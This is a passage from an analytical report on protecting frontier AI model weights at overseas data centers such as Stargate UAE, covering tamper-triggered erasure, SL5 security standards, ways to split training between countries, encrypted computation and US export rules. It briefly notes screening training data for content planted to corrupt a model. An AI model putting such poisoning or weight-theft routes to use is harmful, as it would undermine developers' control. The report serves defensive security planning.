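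A device can erase a 32-byte key by overwriting it in well under a millisecond. Overwriting 288 GB of HBM once, at the 8 terabytes per second that a Blackwell GPU's memory can handle, would take about 36 milliseconds. Both are much faster than anyone can open a case and attach a probe, provided that the sensors and the erasure circuit have their own power supply. Cutting the power without overwriting is less reliable, because HBM keeps its contents for a short time after losing power, and for longer when it is cold.

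False alarms are a bigger problem than speed. If each of 1,250 servers had a sensor that gave a false alarm once every ten years, the site would have 125 false alarms a year, or about one every three days. If each alarm erased only one server, the training run would lose the work since its last checkpoint and restart on a spare, as it does after ordinary failures. If each alarm erased the whole site and the developer had to fly in inspectors for two days before releasing new keys, the site would be idle about two days in every five. One such stop on 10,000 GPUs would waste 480,000 GPU-hours, worth about $1.4 million at an assumed $3 an hour.

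A host could exploit the tamper sensors by causing vibration, a brief power dip or a cooling failure, which might set them off without any visible sign of an attack. After enough interruptions, the developer would be tempted to make the sensors less sensitive. Staff also need a way to switch the sensors off when they open cases for legitimate repairs. Permission to do so should come from the developer's home country, for one server at a time, and only after that server has erased its contents and lost its authorization to request keys.

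### A secret copy and an armed takeover

Erasing only the server that is opened works well against a technician who opens cases in secret. In the earlier example, a server of eight GPUs holds an eighth of the model, so opening it would erase that eighth, while the other copies on the site would keep running. The technician would get none of the weights, and the developer would have a reason to investigate.

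Soldiers who seize running machines don't need to open them, because they can try the administrators' own tools. Stopping them requires a site-wide response, and they would probably cut the connection to the United States before an operator there could order one.

A timer could protect the weights if the data center lost its outside connection. Each server would need a fresh signed permission from the developer's home country every few minutes, and would erase its keys and memory if none arrived. People at the site could start an erasure but not cancel one, so threatening them would not stop it. The timer would have to run in tamper-responsive hardware, because otherwise a host that had taken over the server's software could stop the timer.

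The hard choice is how long the timer should wait. A fast link can carry the 2 TB of weights in 160 seconds, so even the standard's 5-minute alarm response may be too slow once an attacker can read them. But with a two-minute limit, any longer break in the connection would stop the run. In the Gulf, a missile that hit a cable could set off the timer just as a raid would. The developer could install several independent links to make a lost connection less likely, and keep recent checkpoints at home so that an unnecessary erasure would be expensive but recoverable.

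Like revoking a key, erasure does nothing about a copy that someone has already made.

### Training needs more openness than inference

In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could run inference at all under SL5. RAND now says a company can, if users accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Because these limits make such sites unsuitable for general use, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

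Inference fits these limits because its software rarely changes and only requests and answers cross the boundary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats sites for training frontier models as a distinct class of infrastructure because so much value is concentrated in their hardware, weights, algorithms and training data. Training exposes these assets to more people and software than inference does.

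Bringing in the training text is the easier part. At about 4 bytes per token, 30 trillion tokens would be 120 TB, roughly what fits on one of the large drives described earlier. A diode or a guarded delivery could handle that. The standard requires the site to hold outside data in a separate area and screen it for content planted to corrupt the model, though according to the standard, nobody can yet reliably detect such content when a capable attacker wrote it.

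The frequent changes to training code are harder to manage. Under the standard, engineers would have to test and sign each fix before it reached an enclave, even when a run had gone wrong and they wanted to try something immediately. They could at least do this from their home country, because the secure network may include offices in places such as San Francisco. Working remotely would help with recruitment, since Thiergart says that frontier engineers don't want to move to a data center in the desert. It would also keep most staff away from the host, though technicians would still have to be on site.

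Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds, makes it harder to stay within the enclave's outbound limit. Under the standard, AI-written research experiments run on confined machines outside the enclave. If a model's training tasks ran there too, everything it wrote would count against the limit. The limit of half a megabit per second allows about 16,000 tokens per second for the entire site, and a large run would probably produce far more. The developer would then have to either move the task software into the enclave, which gives reviewers more code to check, or raise the limit.

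The standard also bars direct network connections between enclaves in different buildings, which it says may make training across several sites infeasible. It mentions exchanging gradients once a day on physical drives as a speculative alternative, whereas ordinary training exchanges them at every step. If the later phases of the Abu Dhabi campus are scattered across the country, as The Straits Times reported, a developer following the standard could not join them into one cluster for a normal training run.

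### Cost and schedule

For comparison, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against organized crime and insiders that it says companies should be able to introduce within 6 to 12 months. The SL5 task force aims to make SL5 an option by 2028 or 2029, meaning that a company could activate it within six months of deciding to. The six-month timeline assumes that the company already has the right facilities and chips, which, according to the standard, can't be added at short notice.

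RAND is more optimistic about its inference site, which it says developers can build today with proven technology. It recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so its claim is that the parts exist, not that a finished site has been shown to work. Members of the SL5 team are building mock data centers with frontier developers, according to a staff profile published by MATS, a research training program.

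*SL5 Standard for AI Security* gives no construction costs. Thiergart says that the strict separation of information typical of secret government programs would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies, but doesn't estimate them. The lost productivity could matter more than the price of the building. A developer that goes abroad to get computing power sooner would gain little if its engineers then worked at half speed, and it would probably ask for exceptions to the security rules.

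*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, analyzes threats and gaps and makes basic recommendations. It may influence what ordinary sites do in the meantime. Mondaq's legal summary, *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026), says the draft divides responsibility among operators, tenants and model owners but emphasizes operators most. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate a cluster that G42 builds, so the contracts would have to settle who controls the doors, the cameras and the repair workshop.

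### Claimed security measures in Abu Dhabi

The most specific public claims about security at the campus come from AI in Arabia's *Stargate UAE Just Added an Air-Gapped Security Layer*. The article says the UAE Cybersecurity Council announced new measures on April 22, 2026, after a spokesperson linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard named the site as a target. It attributes the measures to G42, the Emirati investment company MGX, OpenAI, Oracle and Cisco.

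According to the article, the site now has separate zones for commercial inference, government work and frontier training, and the training zone has no path to the internet. G42 and Cisco keep a signed record of every server from the factory to the rack. Private fiber connects the campus to G42's headquarters. The government has designated the campus as critical infrastructure, so the choice of vendors is subject to national security review.

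These claims need confirmation from the companies or the council before anyone relies on them. The article names no outside inspector and reports no test of the measures. It lists the air-gapped zone as "live" on April 22 but expects the first 100 megawatts of power only in the third quarter of the year, so in April the zone was very likely no more than a plan or an empty room. Its figure of $7 billion for the first three phases is also hard to reconcile with the $30 billion that The Straits Times gives for Stargate UAE alone.

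Even if every claim is accurate, the measures mainly protect against Iran and other outsiders. An air gap stops remote hackers but not someone in the building. A record of each server's origin helps detect swapped hardware, but here a company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser would help keep the record. The article doesn't say which zones the private fiber serves. If it reaches the training zone, an American developer would need to know what can travel over it to G42.

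The critical infrastructure designation could even make the site harder to protect from the host. An SL5 site abroad would need guards, builders and repair companies that the host doesn't control, and a national security review of vendors would let the UAE government reject them.

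## Can the final checkpoint be kept out of the country?

A developer that doubts both the chips and the building can try to keep the most valuable version of its model away from them. It would send part of the work abroad and do the rest at home, so that the host could copy only an earlier or incomplete model. There are four main ways to divide the work:

| Arrangement | What runs abroad | What the host could copy |
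|---|---|---|
| Finish pretraining at home | The first 90% or so of pretraining | A nearly complete base model |
| Post-train at home | All of pretraining | A complete base model |
| Keep some layers at home | Part of every training step | A model with layers missing |
| Keep all large models at home | Small experiments, data preparation, software for practice tasks | Small models, code and data |

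Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into the model the company sells. A developer that finishes pretraining at home would normally do post-training there too.

### The last tenth of pretraining, by formula

During pretraining, developers track the loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model, fitted a formula for the loss at the end of a run. With the coefficients listed in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) and the constant from *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), it reads:

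*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. The constant stands for the part of text that no model could predict. The second term falls as the model gets larger, and the third falls as it trains on more text. For the trillion-weight model in the earlier examples:

18 trillion tokens: 1.69 + 0.0338 + 0.0798 = 1.8036

20 trillion tokens: 1.69 + 0.0338 + 0.0775 = 1.8013

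The last 2 trillion tokens lower the loss by about 0.002. By the same formula, the model that stopped at 18 trillion tokens is as good as one with about 820 billion weights trained on all 20 trillion. Even a run that stopped halfway would have a loss only 0.017 higher. If the formula captured everything that matters, withholding the last tenth of pretraining would protect almost nothing.

There are several reasons not to rely on it. The example run would take about 200 times as much computation as Chinchilla, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula predicts poorly when researchers fit it to small runs and apply it to much larger ones. The formula also treats every token alike, although developers choose some of their data much more carefully than the rest. Finally, the formula describes finished runs, but a checkpoint copied at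 18 trillion tokens comes from the middle of a run, before the developer has taken the usual final steps.

### What developers save for the end

The most important of those steps is to lower the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights. Many developers hold it steady for most of the run and lower it only near the end. Large updates help the model learn quickly but keep the weights jumping around a good solution, and smaller ones let them settle. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the loss falls much faster while the learning rate is being lowered than during the rest of training.

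Developers often bring in their best data at the same point. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, describe a stage between pretraining and post-training that combines better data, a new learning-rate schedule and longer texts. It is hard to tell which change has the largest effect. *MiniLingua* (2025) attributes a sharp drop in loss over the last 10% of its run to better data, while *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) points out that its run changed the learning rate, the data and the text length together, so the loss curve doesn't show the effect of each.

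Open models allow a more direct check, because some of their developers publish checkpoints from before and after these last phases. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for several such checkpoints on the same tests. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge, and the math and code columns are averages over several benchmarks.

| Model | Share of tokens in the last phases | Math | Code | MMLU |
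|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 4% | 48.4 → 69.7 | 29.8 → 39.7 | 71.7 → 76.9 |
| Marin 32B | 17% | 25.8 → 49.3 | 13.9 → 30.8 | 69.5 → 75.7 |
| K2 V2 70B | 18% | 46.1 → 72.8 | 35.4 → 38.3 | 75.2 → 75.6 |
| Apertus 70B | 20% | 34.2 → 40.6 | 17.8 → 23.0 | 67.3 → 69.3 |

The formula would not predict a 21-point gain in math from 4% of the tokens. General knowledge changes much less, presumably because the model has already learned it. Some of the math gain may also come from practice with the kinds of problems in the tests, since the Olmo team chose this data to improve math and code.

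The kind of training can matter more than the amount, as an older model in the series shows. *How2Everything* (2026) found that OLMo 2 7B's score on How2Bench, a test of writing step-by-step instructions, rose from 8.8 to 10.4 over the last fifth of ordinary pretraining, then to 22.3 in the short phase that followed.

A developer that wants to withhold something from the host government should therefore move the run home before the special data is introduced, rather than after a fixed share of the tokens. Moving the run is easy because the training state can be transferred over a fast link in minutes. If the whole run would take 90 days abroad, the last tenth would take nine days on an equally large cluster at home, or 90 days on one a tenth the size.

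### How cheaply the host could finish the job

The phase that adds so much is also one of the cheapest for a host to repeat. For Olmo 3, this phase took about a day and a half on 1,024 GPUs, out of 47 days for all its base training. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues use, that comes to about $74,000. The team also published the data, so a host that copied a checkpoint from just before this phase would not have to work out its own recipe. A frontier developer's own data is probably better than anything public, and finishing a trillion-weight model would cost far more. Even so, the host would have to do only a small fraction of the training.

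A developer might be willing to leave the host a checkpoint from before the learning-rate decay, but that checkpoint is undamaged, and many researchers would ask for it. *Agaram 2.5B* notes that a short decay can finish any checkpoint from the steady part of a run. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* asks developers to release weights and optimizer state from before the decay because they are more useful for further training. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports the same view.

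Withholding the end of pretraining would therefore delay a host that has accelerators and competent engineers. It would do more to stop a host that has neither, or one that wants a model it can use immediately.

### What post-training adds

Keeping post-training at home as well widens the gap. Post-training usually has two or three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers, often with the reasoning written out. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) on practice tasks usually comes last.

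Ettinger and colleagues report scores after each stage for Olmo 3 Think, the 32-billion-weight reasoning model. AIME is an American school math competition, and IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After RL | After 21 more days of RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
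| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |

The biggest gain probably comes before the first column. The base model scored about 44 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and after supervised fine-tuning it scored 95.6. The two scores come from different test suites, and part of the difference comes from the later test allowing 32,768 tokens of output, which gave the model more room to reason. Still, most of the model's usefulness at math seems to come from the supervised stage.

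A host with a stolen base model could carry out that stage. The Olmo team trained on about 2.25 million examples and used two open models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, to generate much of the reasoning in them. One training run took 36 hours on 256 GPUs, or about $18,000 at the same price. The later RL took more compute, with the extra 21 days on 224 GPUs using roughly 113,000 GPU-hours, about a tenth of what base training used. The team stopped because it ran out of computing power, while the scores were still rising.

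Olmo 3 is small, and commercial developers now use much more computation for this part of training. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, wrote in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it had scaled up RL twentyfold on the same pretrained model and used more computation for post-training than for pretraining the base. Cursor says that 85% of the computation for the later Composer 2.5 went into additional training and RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found a similar trend in controlled experiments, where the best share of computation for RL rose from about 20% for models with 50 million weights to 28% for models with 680 million. However, those models are thousands of times smaller than a frontier model.

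If most of the effort moves into post-training, a developer withholds more from the host by doing that stage at home. But a host that stole the base model could do its own post-training. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot had published. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the result ranked third on an independent index of coding agents. The host would start from a similar position, although it would also need engineers, data and a computing budget comparable to Cursor's.

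Researchers disagree about how much additional RL will improve models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses the researcher Toby Ord's argument that RL mainly teaches models to make good use of longer answers, and that it improves them little for the computation it needs. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, replies that there is little data on RL scaling. If Ord is right, a host would lose less by stopping after a modest amount of RL, and it would have to spend heavily on running the model to benefit from more.

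### Reinforcement learning needs fresh weights

Post-training at home requires a large data center at home, mainly because of RL. A typical training step goes like this:

1. Generating machines load the current weights and write many answers to each task.
2. A grader scores the answers, for example by running the code or checking the final number.
3. Training machines compare each score with the others for the same task, then adjust the weights to make the better answers more likely.
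4. The training machines send the new weights to the generating machines.

The first step, generation, takes most of the computing power. In INTELLECT-2, an RL run that the company Prime Intellect spread over the internet, the generating machines used four times as much computation as the training machines, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). RL also uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Epoch AI assumes that RL gets 5 to 20% of a chip's theoretical speed, compared with 15 to 35% for pretraining.

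If a developer short of power at home sends the generating machines abroad and keeps only the training machines, the site abroad will still hold a model only a few steps older than the finished one when the run ends. Every generating machine, or small group of them, needs a complete and recent copy of the model. Developers can let the copies fall a little behind so that the machines can keep generating while new weights are on the way. Epoch AI puts the usual lag at two to five steps.

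Sending the weights over a fast link takes only minutes, so distance is no obstacle. If generation is four-fifths of the computation in RL, the developer must either run it at home, which means doing five times as much RL work there, or run it abroad, which gives that site nearly everything the developer meant to withhold.

A developer can send the task software abroad without the model. A coding exercise, for example, needs ordinary processors to compile and test programs, and these could be anywhere because only text would travel between them and the model. But this makes little use of the accelerators that were the reason for building abroad.

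### Training at two sites with full copies

Developers have other reasons to spread one run over distant sites, mainly that few places can supply enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. The best-known methods for this, from the DiLoCo family, cut traffic between sites by letting each site train alone for a while.

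*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describe the procedure. Every site starts from the same weights θ and trains on its own text for *H* steps, which gives site *i* the weights θᵢ. The sites then average their changes:

Δ = (1/*R*) × [(θ₁ − θ) + (θ₂ − θ) + … + (θ_R − θ)]

Here *R* is the number of sites. A second optimizer uses Δ to update the shared weights, and every site starts the next round from the result.

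If a step takes 10 seconds and the sites combine their work after 500 steps, each site sends one 2 TB update about every 83 minutes. That averages 3.2 gigabits per second, compared with 1.6 terabits per second if they sent the same amount at every step. Epoch AI reports only a small loss in model quality at 500 steps, but the loss grows as sites are added, and going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computation. A newer version, *Decoupled DiLoCo*, lets the sites send their updates at different times, which suits unreliable long-distance links.

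Splitting a training run between sites that work independently does not keep the weights from a host, because each site needs a full copy of the model. A run shared between Texas and Abu Dhabi puts the complete model in both places and updates it every hour or two. The developer also can't quietly bring the last phase home unless the foreign site drops out before that phase begins.

### Splitting the model by layers

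Another method, pipeline parallelism, gives each site only some of the model's layers, so neither site ever has the whole model. Suppose the site abroad has the lower layers and the site at home has the upper ones. The foreign site runs each piece of text through its layers and sends the intermediate results, called activations, to the home site. The home site runs the remaining layers, computes the loss, and sends back the gradients that the foreign site needs to adjust its layers.

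For each token, the activations are a list of numbers whose length is the model's hidden size. Chinchilla's was 8,192, and that of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, was 16,384. With the larger figure and 2 bytes per number, each token takes 32,768 bytes in each direction. Training on 20 trillion tokens in 90 days means about 2.6 million tokens per second, so:

2.57 million × 32,768 bytes ≈ 84 gigabytes per second, or about 670 gigabits per second each way

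The smaller hidden size would halve that. Modern submarine cables carry much more, so a company that can pay for a frontier cluster could probably lease the capacity. Pluralis Research, which works on distributed training, has compressed activations by up to 100 times, which would cut the traffic to about 7 gigabits per second. But its largest models have about 8 billion weights, and Epoch AI does not describe a test at frontier scale.

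Delay is a smaller problem for training. Light travels through glass fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a signal takes at least 75 milliseconds each way over an assumed 15,000-kilometer cable route between Abu Dhabi and Virginia. The sites can divide a batch into many small pieces and work on some while others are in transit. They then lose roughly one round trip per step, which is 0.15 seconds of a 10-second step, or 1.5%.

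Unlike pretraining, RL and inference require the model to write one token at a time, with each token depending on the last. An answer therefore needs a round trip between sites for every token, which limits it to about seven tokens per second. At that rate, an answer of 32,768 tokens would take at least 82 minutes. The sites could generate thousands of answers at once to stay busy, but each training step still couldn't finish until the slowest answers were done. A developer could split pretraining by layers and then do all the RL at home.

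The split protects the model only in proportion to the share of layers kept at home. If the home site keeps half of the layers, it does about half of the computation, so the developer has to build half of the cluster at home. If it keeps a tenth, the host could copy the other nine-tenths and train replacements for the missing layers. How much that would cost at frontier scale is an open question, but it would probably be much less than a full run. Keeping only middle layers at home would be particularly bad, because the foreign site would have all of those layers' inputs and outputs, which are ideal for training a substitute.

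Pluralis researchers have looked at a related danger. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, consider volunteers who each train one part of a model, and an attacker who keeps leaving and rejoining to collect the parts one at a time. Their defense changes neighboring parts together. If one part ends by multiplying by a matrix *V* and the next begins by multiplying by *U*, the system picks a random invertible matrix *T* and makes these replacements:

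*V* → *VT*  *U* → *T*⁻¹*U*

Since *VTT*⁻¹*U* = *VU*, the complete model works exactly as it did before. But a copy of *V* from Monday no longer works with a copy of *U* from Friday. In tests on models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights, repairing mismatched parts took at least 60% as many tokens as training from scratch. In the same tests, the defense added 1.6% to training time.

The method assumes an attacker who controls only a small share of the machines. A host government controls every machine at its site, so it can copy all the layers there at the same moment and get a compatible set. The method could still help if the host later stole the layers kept at home by other means, because its older copies wouldn't match them. It could also help a developer that spread a model over several countries, unless those governments copied their parts at the same time and shared them.

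Splitting by layers also conflicts with the other defenses. The draft SL5 standard gives half a megabit per second as an example limit on outgoing data, and the uncompressed traffic in this example is more than a million times that. A link fast enough for that traffic could carry 2 TB in 24 seconds, so an intruder in the home network might use it to send the missing layers abroad. A broken cable would also stop the run almost at once, while sites using DiLoCo could keep training for an hour.

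### Computing on encrypted weights

In principle, the developer could send the whole model abroad without letting anyone there read it. Homomorphic encryption allows a machine to add and multiply encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer. Multiparty computation splits each number into random-looking shares held by different machines, which calculate together without any of them having the original number. Unlike a TEE, neither method relies on a chip's security to keep the weights secret.

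Homomorphic encryption would make the weights take up hundreds of times more memory. *Cachemir* (2026) tested homomorphic inference on models of up to 8 billion weights with one Nvidia A100 GPU. Its settings pack 32,768 numbers into each ciphertext. A full-size ciphertext consists of two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients of 1,763 bits each. That is 29 megabytes, or about 880 bytes per number, compared with 2 bytes unencrypted. A trillion weights encrypted this way would take up about 880 TB and fill the memory of more than 3,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, compared with seven for the unencrypted weights.

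More GPUs don't necessarily help. *TurboFHE* (2026) reports that an earlier system, Cerium, ran more slowly on eight consumer GPUs than on four because the links between them were the bottleneck. *TurboFHE* plans the work around such limits, but it also covers only inference. Work of this kind usually aims to hide a customer's text from the company running the model. Hiding the weights as well would be even slower, because it would require many more multiplications of one encrypted number by another.

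Multiparty computation is no closer to being practical. PUMA, one of the systems that *FESC* (2026) cites, can run LLaMA-7B securely in five minutes, according to its paper's title. Even on the generous assumption that those five minutes covered a thousand tokens, putting 20 trillion tokens through the model once would take 19 years on 10,000 such systems. Training a trillion-weight model would take around 8,000 years, because the model is about 140 times larger and training takes about three times as much computation per token as running it. PUMA is a few years old and newer systems are faster, but they would have to be tens of thousands of times faster. Long and colleagues also consider the cost of cryptographic methods prohibitive at scale.

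### Sending only work that doesn't need the weights

A developer could instead keep its large models at home and use the foreign site for everything else, which could be a substantial share of its computing. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for a minority of research and development computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the rest goes into experiments, many of which don't need a full-size model. For instance, the Olmo team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer and then applied it to the 32-billion-weight model.

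Some of the remaining work needs frontier weights, such as testing a new model or having a strong model write training data for the next one. Small experiments would also still expose the code and methods that make a large run succeed. A host that learned those could use them to improve its own models, and changing the keys later would not prevent this. But this is the safest of the four arrangements for the weights themselves, because they are never within the host's reach.

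It removes most of the reason for going abroad, though, if the developer needs the foreign site for its largest run. But a company that mainly lacks computing power for research could move thousands of small experiments to the Gulf and free its American clusters for the frontier model.

### Serving the finished model from the same site

All of these arrangements fail if the developer later runs the finished model in the host's territory. A company could do the last phase of pretraining and all the RL at home, keep the final checkpoint under American-held encryption keys, and still end up loading it onto servers in Abu Dhabi to serve customers. The host would have the same physical access to those servers as to the ones used for training. A single server could hold a complete copy of the weights, and the host would have more time to extract it, because a company may serve a model for a year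 or more.

The developer could serve Gulf customers from the United States instead. If the whole model runs there, distance adds one round trip to the start of each reply rather than to every token. Few people would notice the assumed 150-millisecond delay before an answer that takes several seconds, but it would matter for live speech or software that makes many short requests in a row. The developer could also serve a smaller or older model locally and send difficult requests to the United States.

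Neither solution suits Stargate UAE well, because its backers mostly plan to run finished models there, partly for the UAE's own government. A government may want its sensitive requests processed inside the country, and it may also insist on the best available model. The developer would then have to put the final weights on servers in the UAE, even if it had trained them elsewhere.

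## What do US export rules and host-country law say about weights held abroad?

A developer that keeps weights in another country has to follow two sets of laws. US export rules can restrict what an American company sends abroad and set conditions on it, while the host country's law determines what officials may demand from a data center there. In January 2025, the United States put export controls on the weights of the most advanced models for the first time. It never enforced those controls and removed them in November 2026.

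### The license requirement for weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which commercial goods, software and technology need a license to leave the United States, and gives each controlled item a code. In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, created the code 4E091 for the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not publish the weights.

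According to LexBlog, the rule required a license to send weights to any country if training had used more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the trillion-weight model in the earlier examples would have been just over the threshold:

6 × 10¹² weights × 2 × 10¹³ tokens = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

After 16 trillion of its 20 trillion tokens, the model would have used 0.96 × 10²⁶ operations. On a plain reading, no checkpoint saved up to that point would have needed a license, though by the loss formula the last of them would have been only slightly worse than the final one.

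The rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download, and closed models weaker than the best downloadable one. A license exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, let companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries send controlled weights to many destinations without applying for a license each time, if they met security conditions.

The bureau's reasoning applies well to the risk from a host government. It argued that sending advanced models abroad increases the risk of theft or diversion, even when the recipient is trustworthy and the country is an ally with good export controls. It also accepted that American developers might have to build large clusters and store models abroad to serve foreign customers. The rule was therefore meant to allow the most advanced weights outside the United States only under strict security, and to steer large training clusters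 toward countries with a low risk of diversion.

Weights trained in Abu Dhabi never leave the United States, which makes it legally difficult to apply US export controls to them. The diffusion rule dealt with this through a "foreign direct product" provision, which extends US controls to certain items made in other countries. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* applied this provision to 4E091 weights produced by a plant outside the United States, subject to further conditions. The provision was evidently meant to cover models trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

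The bureau also added a "red flag" for American cloud companies that help some foreign customers train covered models, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). If the customer exported the weights without a license, the provider could be liable for aiding the violation, so it was supposed to ask about the customer's plans first.

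Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule and had until January 2026 to meet some of its security requirements. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), the later deadline applied to security commitments by companies exporting weights under the new exception and by "validated end users", which are data centers the bureau approves in advance.

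### Unenforced for 18 months, then removed

The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, two days before the first deadline, that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and US allies. The announcement did not change the regulations, so the license requirement for weights stayed in the text, but the government did not enforce it.

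| Period | License requirement for weights in the regulations | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| January 13 to May 12, 2025 | Yes | Companies did not have to comply yet |
| May 13, 2025 to November 18, 2026 | Yes | None, by announcement |
| Since November 19, 2026 | No | None |

The same non-enforcement policy also loosened controls on chips. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the policy gave Chinese companies outside China a way to buy advanced chips for about a year, until Commerce issued new guidance. It was unclear how many chips they had bought by then.

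A new rule on chips took effect on November 19, 2026 and formally repealed most of the diffusion rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the provisions removed, including code 4E091, the foreign direct product provision for weights, the license exception and the program for approving data centers in advance. That program had existed since 2024 and let foreign data centers receive chips faster if they accepted security conditions. The government therefore gave up two ways of setting security requirements for American technology abroad, through controls on weights and through conditions on data centers.

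A developer now apparently needs no special license to put frontier weights on a server in Abu Dhabi, or in most other countries. General US restrictions on dealing with sanctioned parties and on helping weapons programs still apply. They depend on who receives something and how they use it, and they don't set a standard for protecting the weights.

### What the UAE rule allows

US export rules have addressed the UAE in more detail for chips than for model weights. Companies still generally need a license to send advanced AI chips there, but the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, effective July 10, 2026, exempted a list of approved recipients. It also moved the UAE into a group of favored countries and made some recipients eligible for License Exception STA, which covers certain military, satellite and industrial goods.

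| Recipient | Advanced chips without a license | Goods under STA | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None stated |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None stated |

The exemption for chips applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Approval for government agencies doesn't cover state-owned companies or government contractors, which must request their own. Anthropic is not on the list of American companies. MGX, the Emirati investment company, isn't on the list either, but the bureau says it intends to look favorably on license applications involving it.

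G42 and Core42 have to become US companies by April 6, 2027 or apply again to keep their approval. The rule does not define what would make them American. If they apply, the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that Emirati officials promised that American investors would own most of G42. Majority American ownership could give Washington more oversight of the company, but it would not move the servers out of the UAE.

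The April deadline is also a limited deterrent to theft because it covers only these two firms. If G42 lost its approval, UAE government agencies, OpenAI and Oracle could still import advanced chips without a license. Washington could also revoke those rights quickly, since the bureau issued the rule without a public comment period. But that would require a new decision, whereas G42's approval lapses automatically unless the bureau acts.

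### The security conditions that lapsed

The July rule does not mention model weights and sets no security requirements for data centers. Its safeguards are mainly meant to stop goods from reaching the wrong country. The bureau points to the UAE's own trade controls and to an American export control officer stationed there, who works with local authorities to monitor shipments. The officer might notice a missing server but would be unlikely to notice a copied checkpoint. The rule's only direct link to data center security is that American companies can use STA to import equipment such as thermal imaging cameras.

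Earlier shipments came with more conditions. According to Just Security, in November 2025 Commerce authorized Nvidia Blackwell chips for G42 and for Humain, a Saudi AI company, enough to fill a 100-megawatt data center in each country. Commerce attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements." The licenses also limited Chinese companies' remote access to data centers in the UAE. G42 had received only a first batch of unspecified size when the July rule took effect.

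New chips for approved recipients now arrive without those conditions. The conditions on the first batch have probably lapsed too, because section 750.7 of the export regulations generally releases exporters and recipients from license conditions once the same goods no longer need a license. OpenAI, Oracle and G42 could still agree to similar measures in their contracts, but the US government could not enforce them through a license.

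By contrast, a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) attaches conditions to certain chips licensed for China and Macau. Recipients must screen their customers rigorously to prevent unauthorized remote access. These conditions don't address who can read a model stored on the chips, but they show that the US government still regulates how recipients operate when it considers the risk high enough.

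### The case for the UAE rule and the case against it

The US government's main reason for the July rule is its alliance with the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support for the US campaign against Iran (Operation Epic Fury), and its commitment to preventing the misuse of American technology. The UAE also reaffirmed its promise to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American data centers.

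A Just Security article argues that the United States gave up control over computing power and got little in return. The UAE apparently made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. The article adds that President Trump's family has financial ties, through a cryptocurrency firm, to the royal who owns G42. It warns that protecting weights from cyber theft may become harder because the US government now has less visibility, legal authority and freedom to act in the Gulf.

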